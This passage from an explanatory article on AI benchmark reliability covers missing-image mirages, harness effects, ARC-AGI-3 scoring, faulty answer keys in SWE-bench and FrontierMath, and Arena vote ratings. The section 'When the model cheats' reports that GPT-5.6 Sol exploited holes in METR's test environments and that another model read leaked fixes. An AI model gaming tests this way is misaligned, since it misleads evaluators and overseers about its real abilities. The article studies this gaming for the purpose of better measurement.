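Asadi and colleagues accept that the cleaned scores have no absolute meaning and can only be used to compare the models used in the cleaning. They stress that the order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. Both times, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places. The two models were only 0.4 points apart on MedXpertQA-MM before cleaning and 1.1 points apart on MMMU-Pro after it, so neither change means much. Asadi and colleagues also recommend reporting the score without images beside the usual one, which keeps all the questions and lets readers judge how much the images added.

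### Teaching models to decline

A better benchmark doesn't stop a model from inventing an X-ray. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the behaviour to training. A model learns from questions that come with the right image, and it never gets an example in which the correct response is to say that the image is missing. It also loses little by ignoring images if the text makes the answer easy to predict. For the best possible model that uses the image and the best that ignores it, the difference in average training loss is

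H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V).

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer A given only the question Q, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the model also has the image V. Suppose the answer to a type of question is yes 95% of the time and the image always determines the answer. A model that ignores the image then loses only about 0.29 bits of information per question, compared with one bit if yes and no were equally common.

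Their training method, TIDE, has two stages. The first stage trains the part of the model that connects images to text, so that it matches each question with the correct image rather than a wrong one. In the second, the model gets each question four times: with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another patient's X-ray) and an unrelated image. It learns to answer when the image is correct and to decline in the other three cases.

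The team applied TIDE to ten openly available models, some more than once with different random starting points. On 1,000 new questions with blank or wrong images, the original models produced mirages in 45.0% to 88.2% of cases, and the TIDE-trained models in 2.9% to 18.1%. After training, mirages on blank images disappeared. On MMStar, a benchmark outside the training data, the mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% and accuracy stayed within a point of the original.

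Most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images of the right kind, which are hard for people too. When two people judged a sample of responses, they disagreed on 46 of 140 cases with such images and 13 of 140 with blank images. A model that fails on wrong images of the right kind isn't necessarily ignoring them, so researchers have also begun to look for signs of mirages in models' internal activity.

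The trained models passed a test that used the same three kinds of bad input as their training. The result on MMStar suggests that they learned more than the training questions, but they may not decline when an image is damaged or out of date. Some models also declined to answer when the image was valid. In four training runs of one model that differed only in their random starting point, the share of valid images it declined ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%. A hospital that used the model from the worst run would receive few invented findings, but its staff would have to read a quarter of the valid scans themselves.

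## Running conditions and scoring rules

The same model can score very differently under different conditions, as GPT-5.4 did in esoteric programming languages. A score therefore depends on the whole set-up, including the model, its harness (also called a scaffold), the tools and memory the harness provides, the computing budget, and the rule that turns results into a number.

### Harnesses and providers

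Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of developers, compared the parts of this set-up and found that the harness mattered most among the things an evaluator controls. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an openly available model, by up to 15.

Evaluators usually send questions to a model over the internet, and several companies may offer the same open model. Epoch AI ran several such models through different providers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The provider affected every model's score, and providers handled the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models such as Qwen3. Some providers rejected requests, returned empty answers or cut answers short. One never received the setting for reasoning effort, so OpenAI's open model gpt-oss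 scored the same at all three effort levels. Someone who saw only those scores might have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help.

If a request still failed after three retries, Epoch AI counted the question as wrong. This rule is fair to the providers' customers, who do get such errors, but a failed request is weak evidence about a model's ability. Epoch AI normally resolves errors before it publishes a score.

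Faults can also remove tasks from a test. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems. A system that solved 70% of those 477 tasks would score 67% if the missing 23 counted as failures.

The best harness depends on the question. Epoch AI considers a standard harness sufficient for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best systems can do. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, compares models using one plain command-line harness for all of them. Even a uniform harness may favor one developer's models if it better suits the way they were trained.

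### The margin of error in a score

Epoch AI also varied the prompt and the randomness setting for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond. The scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. If a model's score is p on n questions, the standard error of the score is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 80% on 198 questions has a standard error of 2.8 points. The 95% range is about two standard errors either way, or roughly 74% to 86%. This calculation treats the questions as a random sample of similar ones, so it doesn't account for leaked questions or a bad harness.

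If two models answered separate sets of questions, each would need to answer about 1,300 before a lead of 83% to 80% became statistically significant. Models usually answer the same questions, which makes the comparison more sensitive, but the significance of a lead then depends on how many questions each model got right that the other missed, and total scores don't show this. A three-point lead on 198 questions is six answers. If the leader got six questions right that the other model missed, and missed none that the other got right, luck would produce a lead that large only about 3% of the time. If those counts were 20 and 14, the lead would still be six, but luck would produce one at least that large about 39% of the time.

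Evaluators commonly run GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the results. This reduces the noise from randomness in the model's answers, but not the uncertainty from having only 198 questions.

### The games of ARC-AGI-3

The benchmark described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) shows how much the conditions can matter. It consists of puzzle games without instructions. The player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Early levels introduce each game's rules, and later ones combine them. The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private. The private games are harder, and most of their rules don't appear in the public ones.

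Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed at first sight. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI estimates from the published logs of the public games that the average tester scored 48%.

The score depends on the number of actions as well as on success. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took, and uses the middle person's count as the baseline, h. (With an even number of people, it uses the higher of the two middle counts.) A system that completes the level in a actions scores:

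level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes five times as many scores 4%. The foundation stops an attempt when it reaches five times the baseline. Later levels count for more, and a cap prevents efficient play on early levels from making up for unfinished ones.

The foundation squares the ratio to penalise systems that try moves blindly until something works. In a game with five levels, a system that completes all of them but takes three times as many actions as the baseline scores 11%, while one that matches the baseline on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 20%. A low score may therefore mean that a system failed most levels or that it solved them using many more actions than the baseline.

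At the benchmark's release in March 2026, the best official score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. It excluded special harnesses because their designers can build knowledge of the games into them. To demonstrate this, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but left it at 0.0% on another. The benefit of a harness therefore doesn't carry over reliably between games, although the first result also shows that the official score didn't reflect some of the model's ability.

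### One model with two scores

In July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the private games, OpenAI objected that the official harness was lowering its models' scores. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with a summary, a technique called compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and the model produced a sixth as much text.

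ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. But OpenAI's settings contain no hints about the games, and OpenAI uses them in its own products, so they differ from the help that ARC Prize had set out to exclude. OpenAI ran the experiment itself, using only public games, but ARC Prize soon ran a similar comparison on private ones.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results under two harnesses for OpenAI's new flagship model in September 2026. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

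| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
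| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored 62.7% with its own notes as its only memory and 99.9% with the memory system OpenAI built for it. Chance can't explain the gap, because the standard error of the lower score is at most about 6.5 points on the 55 games in the test. The 99.9% is the best of six results, but Astra scored almost as high, 98.6%, with the same memory system at maximum effort. Even with reasoning turned off, the memory system raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%, so preserved reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

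Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only the second score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the technology news site made this mistake too. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the benchmark. ARC Prize agreed that the model was a major advance. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize declined to call Astra artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. ARC Prize still thinks a general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. The 62.7% score is better for comparing companies' models. The adapter's result is more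 useful to customers whose software has the same memory features, and is stronger evidence of what Astra can do. Neither score measures a model alone, since written notes are also a form of memory that a harness provides.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports a score of 16.53 on the hidden games of the ARC Prize competition, where the first milestone's winner had scored 1.21. Competitors must use open models on a single graphics processor, with no internet connection and a nine-hour limit. The paper also lists scores near 100 from systems built on commercial models, but their developers reported those scores themselves, used the easier public games and had no time limit, so the gap is weak evidence of which design is best.

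Banwait also tested how much the input format matters, using the first level of one public game. When Gemini 3.1 Pro received the grid as a list of numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and never finished. It needed 12 to 24 actions when given a picture, and six when it also had a description of the layout and could run code. Banwait concludes that perception, not planning, holds models back. The ARC Prize Foundation had argued the opposite, because models could succeed with the usual input if they had the right strategy. Banwait's experiment is too small to settle this, since it used one level and one trial of each setup.

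### Effort and computing budget

*Elicitation* is testers' effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools and computing budget. Weak elicitation can lead testers to conclude wrongly that a model lacks an ability. With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, so a tester who tried only the low setting would have missed most of what the model could do even in that harness. With the adapter, Astra scored 98.0% at low effort.

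A higher reasoning setting doesn't always improve results or raise the cost. Astra did worse at low effort than with no reasoning at all, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. The maximum setting was the cheapest in both harnesses, perhaps because better play takes fewer turns. At that setting, the standard harness still cost about $475 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

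Before concluding that a model lacks an ability, testers can raise the budget until the score stops improving and try more than one harness, including the developer's own. Even then, a better method may turn up later.

Testers can also inflate a score by repeatedly changing the conditions and publishing only the best result. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University call this "benchmaxxing", according to TNW. They were commenting on Astra's launch, after which OpenAI changed five published figures, including Astra's hallucination rate, which it changed from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI thought such changes were routine before a launch, because harnesses and settings are still changing, but suggested that companies should say what had changed.

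### Sudden jumps and emergent abilities

A scoring rule can make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose a task has ten steps, the grader gives credit only if all ten are right, and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability p then scores p^10 on average. Raising p from 50% to 70% lifts the score only from 0.1% to 2.8%, which is easy to miss, while raising p from 90% to 99% lifts it from 35% to 90%. If the grader gave equal credit for each correct step, the first improvement would add 20 percentage points to the score and the second would add 9.

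This arithmetic is central to a dispute about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly as they grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extending the trend from the smaller models would not predict it. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed near zero or chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

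Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the choice of metric had created the jumps. An exact-match grader gives a long sum no credit unless every digit is right. When they instead measured how far each answer was from the correct one, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. They also used larger tests, which revealed some ability in small models that had seemed to have none. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will score zero on a 198-question test 82% of the time.

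Wei, Tay and colleagues had already accepted that exact matching can hide gradual gains, but they pointed out that jumps also occur on classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) supports them. On some benchmarks, models did no better than chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even when the researchers used a smoother metric.

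In a later paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation for why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. A model's choice depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one, and the probabilities of the wrong options are hard to predict from the model's size. The choice of metric therefore explains many of the jumps in scores, but probably not all.

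A jump in scores can matter in practice even if it comes entirely from the metric. An accountant who needs correct totals gains nothing when a model improves from five correct digits out of ten to nine, but gains a great deal when it gets all ten right.

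## Wrong answer keys, weak tests and cheating by models

Every score depends on a grader, and graders make mistakes. A grader may reject a right answer because the answer key is wrong or because the tests check for something that wasn't in the question. It may also accept a wrong answer because the tests are too weak or because the model has found a way to bypass them.

Suppose a model is right on a share s of the tasks. If the grader rejects a share a of its right answers and accepts a share b of its wrong ones, the model's score is:

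score = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

If the grader rejects 16% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, a model that is right half the time scores 42% and a perfect model scores 84%. Scores over time would level off at 84%, as if models had stopped improving. If the grader instead accepts 20% of wrong answers and every right one, a model that is never right scores 20% and one that is right half the time scores 60%. As long as the grader's error rates stay the same, either kind of error makes progress look smaller than it is.

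Progress can look larger than it is when a benchmark's grading error rates change. If a model still answers half the questions correctly but the share of its wrong answers that pass the tests rises from 10% to 40%, its score rises from 55% to 70%. This could happen if developers train models to pass the same kind of tests that the benchmark uses.

### How SWE-bench Verified grades a repair

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, took its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each is based on an issue (a bug report or change request) that the project has since resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. The patch must then pass every test in two sets that the model hasn't seen. The tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Those in the second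 passed both before and after the original fix, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else in the program.

Programmers had written many of these tests to check one particular fix, so some of them rejected other correct fixes. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 items to remove such problems, and in August 2024 it released the 500 it kept as SWE-bench Verified. The best models resolved 40% to 52% of them in early 2025, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems. By February 2026 the record was 80.9%, up only six points in six months.

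OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each item. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the items, even though all 138 had passed the earlier review.

In 35.5% of the audited items, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct patch doesn't need. For example, one issue is a request for a program that draws diagrams of code to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so a working patch that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things outside the task. One task describes a single fault in an algebra library, but the original patch fixed three faults and the tests cover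 all three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

About 82 items, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and any score well above that would need an explanation. The limit is not strict, because a correct solution can sometimes pass a faulty test, for example if the model chooses the expected function name by luck or by following the project's conventions. The other 362 items may also have faults that the audit didn't look for.

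The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% over the last six months covered only a quarter of the distance to 100%, but about two-thirds of the distance to the 84% limit. Some of that rise may have come from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the parameter's name and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

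OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every item. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or problem statements in exact detail. GPT-5 had access to the fixes and could have revealed them to the models, so another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks.

OpenAI concluded that new gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful gains in real software development. The evidence that models had seen some items is good, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many points this exposure added. Tests that reject correct patches can't explain the earlier rise from about 50% to 75%, since they only lower scores.

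### The successor had the same faults

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 as broken. In a separate review of the same 286 tasks, software engineers, five per task, marked 249 as broken. The other 445 tasks did not get this closer review, so the audit may have missed faults in them.

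Besides strict tests and incomplete instructions, the audit found misleading instructions and weak tests, which checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers classified weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

Models can pass some of the broken tasks, since otherwise none could score much above 70%. A model that scores 80.3% fails only 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the agents' review marked as broken. Weak tests account for at most 30 of those passes. In the rest, the model probably worked out the unstated requirement or remembered the original fix.

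Scores rose by 57 points, and even by the engineers' higher count in the audit, broken tasks could account for only 34 of them. At least 23 points therefore came from tasks in which the engineers had found no serious fault.

### FrontierMath before and after its correction

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of unpublished mathematics problems. Its hardest group, Tier 4, is at research level. A typical problem would take a specialist several hours, and the hardest would take days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer and gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise.

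Checking such problems takes nearly as much expertise as writing them. When experts reviewed a random sample a second time for Epoch AI, they found errors in about one problem in 20. But in May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, of which Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed seven, which left 43, including two public examples.

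Some of these errors could make a right answer count as wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes an earlier case, on a public example, in which several models had correctly solved the problem as written, but the problem statement contained a mistake.

The table gives scores on the private Tier 4 problems. The old score for GPT-5.4 Pro is from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and its new score is from Doroshenko, who publishes a newsletter of benchmark results. The other figures are less certain because they come from *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article in which the consultancy Digital Applied collected figures from other sites.

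| Model | Old Tier 4 (48 problems) | Corrected Tier 4 (41 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | about 35% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | no figure | 78.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | no figure | 87.8% |

GPT-5.4 Pro went from 18 right answers out of 48 to 24 out of 41. Removing seven problems could have raised its score to 44% at most, so the rest of the gain came from corrected problems or chance differences between runs. GPT-5.5's rise is harder to explain, because it needed about 12 more right answers than before and Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems in the whole tier. Unless nearly all of those went from wrong to right, a difference in settings or chance must have helped.

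According to Digital Applied, Epoch AI said that all models' scores rose while their ranking stayed similar. The corrected results therefore supported the view that models had improved at this kind of mathematics. On the corrected problems, Claude Fable 5 still solved 12 more than GPT-5.4 Pro, too large a gap to attribute to chance. But comparing GPT-5.4 Pro's old score of 38% with Fable 5's 87.8% gives a gain of 50 points, while scoring both models on the same problems gives a gain of 29.

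OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, along with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. If a leak had inflated the model's score, it should have done better on the 28, though Epoch AI found that the difference between the two sets was not statistically significant.

Even when the answer key is correct, a model can get credit without using the skill a problem was meant to test. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the paper. Graders don't need an answer key when a model has to write a full proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check. But Epoch AI notes that someone still has to state the problem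 correctly.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project's code, to find out how often tests accept patches that a project wouldn't want. They came from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified and reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's issues. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of them had passed the tests. The maintainers weren't told which patches came from models, although they may have guessed.

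The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches that their projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. Human graders are inconsistent too, so METR divided every model's result by 68%. If the maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of issues, its adjusted score is 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 points lower on average than the automated grader's. According to METR's summary, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not be merged. The gap is well outside the margin of error, but METR's intervals understate the uncertainty about its size because METR treated the 68% as exact. That figure comes from only 47 human patches, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 82%. A raw score of 34% would be adjusted to 63% at the low end of that range and to 41% at the high end.

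Maintainers sometimes reject patches that work. Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, and the tests should have caught those mistakes. Others were too long or ignored the project's style, and the models may not have known what the project wanted. The models also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after review. METR doesn't claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it expects better prompts to fix many of the faults.

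The gap matters most when converting a score into an amount of useful work. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 50 minutes using the test results and about 8 minutes using the maintainers' decisions. Neither number is precise, but METR considers the large difference between them reliable.

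There is only weak evidence that the gap is growing, which would mean that test scores exaggerated the rate of progress. The adjusted scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR kept only models that had led the benchmark at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

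METR also had maintainers look at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. OpenAI found faulty tests in most of the items it audited, but it asked whether the tests could reject a correct patch, while METR asked whether they had rejected one that a maintainer would merge. Both findings can be true because a model can write a bad patch for an item whose tests are also bad. METR's sample was small and not random, and OpenAI chose items that a strong model had repeatedly failed.

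### When the model cheats

A model can also get credit by interfering with the test or bypassing it. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting faults in the test environment, or by using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. This definition applies whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone.

Sometimes the tester is mostly at fault. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The test environment was set up wrongly and still contained the finished fixes, which the model read.

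Cheating by a model can greatly change its test results. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted the cheating attempts.

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
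|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | No range given |

The upper end of the middle range is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because METR excluded the cheating attempts, which left it with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

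METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model for work it didn't do. Finding a hole in a test may take skill, but not the skill the test is meant to measure. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would count as success under all three methods, so even 11.3 hours could be too high. A better estimate would need new runs with the holes closed and clearer rules. METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

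Without a reliable measurement, METR relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores to judge that the model was not far ahead of the best existing systems at software and research tasks. This is a reasonable judgement, but OpenAI, the company being tested, shared those benchmark scores, and its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

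### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published leaderboard should include an audit trail. The trail would record how people checked the benchmark, what they removed, what hidden requirements its tests impose, what its makers did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some items are cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard should also give a score for those alone.

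OpenAI's audits fall short of this standard because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI published its findings but not its verdict on each task. With a list of the 82 faulty items in SWE-bench Verified, anyone with a model's results could rescore the model on the other 418. They could also check whether its latest gains came from the faulty items, which would suggest that it had memorized answers rather than improved at programming.

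Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on a private coding test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It didn't disclose what the test contained or how anyone had checked it, so outsiders can't tell whether the 4.6-point gain came from better code or a faulty grader.

Full disclosure would ruin a test that has to stay secret, such as FrontierMath. Epoch AI's public record of changes is a workable compromise. It lists the version number, the date and the number of problems corrected or removed, and the older version remains available for comparison. Outsiders still have to trust that the corrections are right.

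An audit can also be one-sided. OpenAI chose the items for its first audit because a model kept failing them, which works well for finding tests that reject right answers but poorly for finding tests that accept wrong ones. Fixing only the first kind of fault will usually raise scores. A fair audit would also have experts review a random sample of the answers that passed, as METR's maintainers did, and check the record of the model's actions in each run for signs of cheating.

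## Human votes and the effect of style

Researchers can't grade a poem, a holiday plan or advice against an answer key, because many different answers are acceptable. Instead, they often show people two answers and ask which they prefer. The best-known leaderboard built on such votes is Chatbot Arena, which opened in April 2023, later became LMArena and is now called Arena.

### How votes become a rating

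A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two models, labelled only A and B. The visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards, so reputation can't easily sway the vote.

Beating a strong model means more than beating a weak one, so the site doesn't rank models by their share of wins. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors from paired contests. Each model has a rating R, and on the site's scale, which comes from chess, the chance that A beats B is:

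P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. A model with a 20-point lead should win about 53% of votes (1 / (1 + 10^−0.05)), and one with a 100-point lead should win about 64%. After about 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's rating has a standard error of roughly 10 points, which is barely precise enough to establish a 20-point lead.

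Only differences between ratings matter, so if every model improved equally, the ratings would stay the same. Voters' standards can also change, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that they have risen.

A single rating per model also hides differences between subjects. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, compared GPT-4 with Meta's Llama 2 70B on small samples of prompts from several topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% of contests on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on film recommendations, equivalent to rating leads of about 590 and 23 points. GPT-4 Turbo judged the contests and may have favoured GPT-4, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference between topics. A model's overall rating therefore depends on what visitors ask, and Chiang and colleagues expected most visitors to be hobbyists and researchers.

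### What voters reward

A voter can see at a glance that an answer is long, tidy and confident, but checking whether it is true may take several minutes. People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they have to go by how the answer sounds, as in the ELIZA effect. Agreement and praise can also win votes, because they are pleasant to read whether or not the answer is right.

To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge a sample of contests between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models, using a search engine to verify facts. The original voters agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 79% of the time when GPT-4 Turbo faced one of the weaker models and 90% when it faced the other. The experts disagreed mostly over prompts with no right answer. The additional disagreement between voters and experts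 came mostly from voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

Much of this agreement could be chance, because almost everyone preferred GPT-4 Turbo most of the time. If voters and experts had chosen it independently at the recorded rates, they would have agreed on 67% to 75% of contests, ignoring ties. The totals are more reliable than the single votes, since both groups put GPT-4 Turbo far ahead, but the voters understated its lead. Against Llama 2 13B, it won 81% of the voters' choices and 87% to 89% of the experts'. That is a lead of about 250 rating points among voters and 330 to 370 among experts. The models in this test are long out of date, and current models' mistakes are probably harder to spot.

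Better judges may not solve the problem if they don't check the facts. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

### Adjusting the ratings for style

In August 2024 LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the site, began to separate the effect of style from the rest of a model's rating. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, a regression that adds four style features to the Bradley-Terry model:

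log-odds(A wins) = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The β terms are the strengths of the two models. Each z compares the two answers on one feature (length, headings, bold text or lists). For length, z is the difference divided by the sum, (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B), rescaled so that the features are comparable. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The program estimates the γ terms and the strengths from the same votes. If longer answers tend to win no matter which model wrote them, the γ for length accounts for that advantage and the models' ratings no longer include it.

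Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for lists, headings and bold text. If the rescaling puts each feature in standard deviations, as is usual, then when two models were equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other had a 56% chance of winning, equivalent to a lead of about 43 rating points.

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
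|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini had ranked level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely because of how their answers looked. The top model kept its place, so style didn't explain the whole ranking.

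The adjustment can also remove credit that a model deserves. A worked explanation makes an answer longer and may also make it more likely to be right, as LMSYS acknowledged. Randomised trials that showed voters the same content at different lengths would separate the two effects. The adjustment also misses any feature that nobody has measured. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone. The same adjustment doesn't suit every task. Arena left it off the web search leaderboard in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

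### The Llama 4 that voters saw

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement credited a leaderboard rating of 1417 to "an experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one released. The rating put the experimental version second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, first attributed the ranking to the released model because he had missed that phrase, and then corrected himself.

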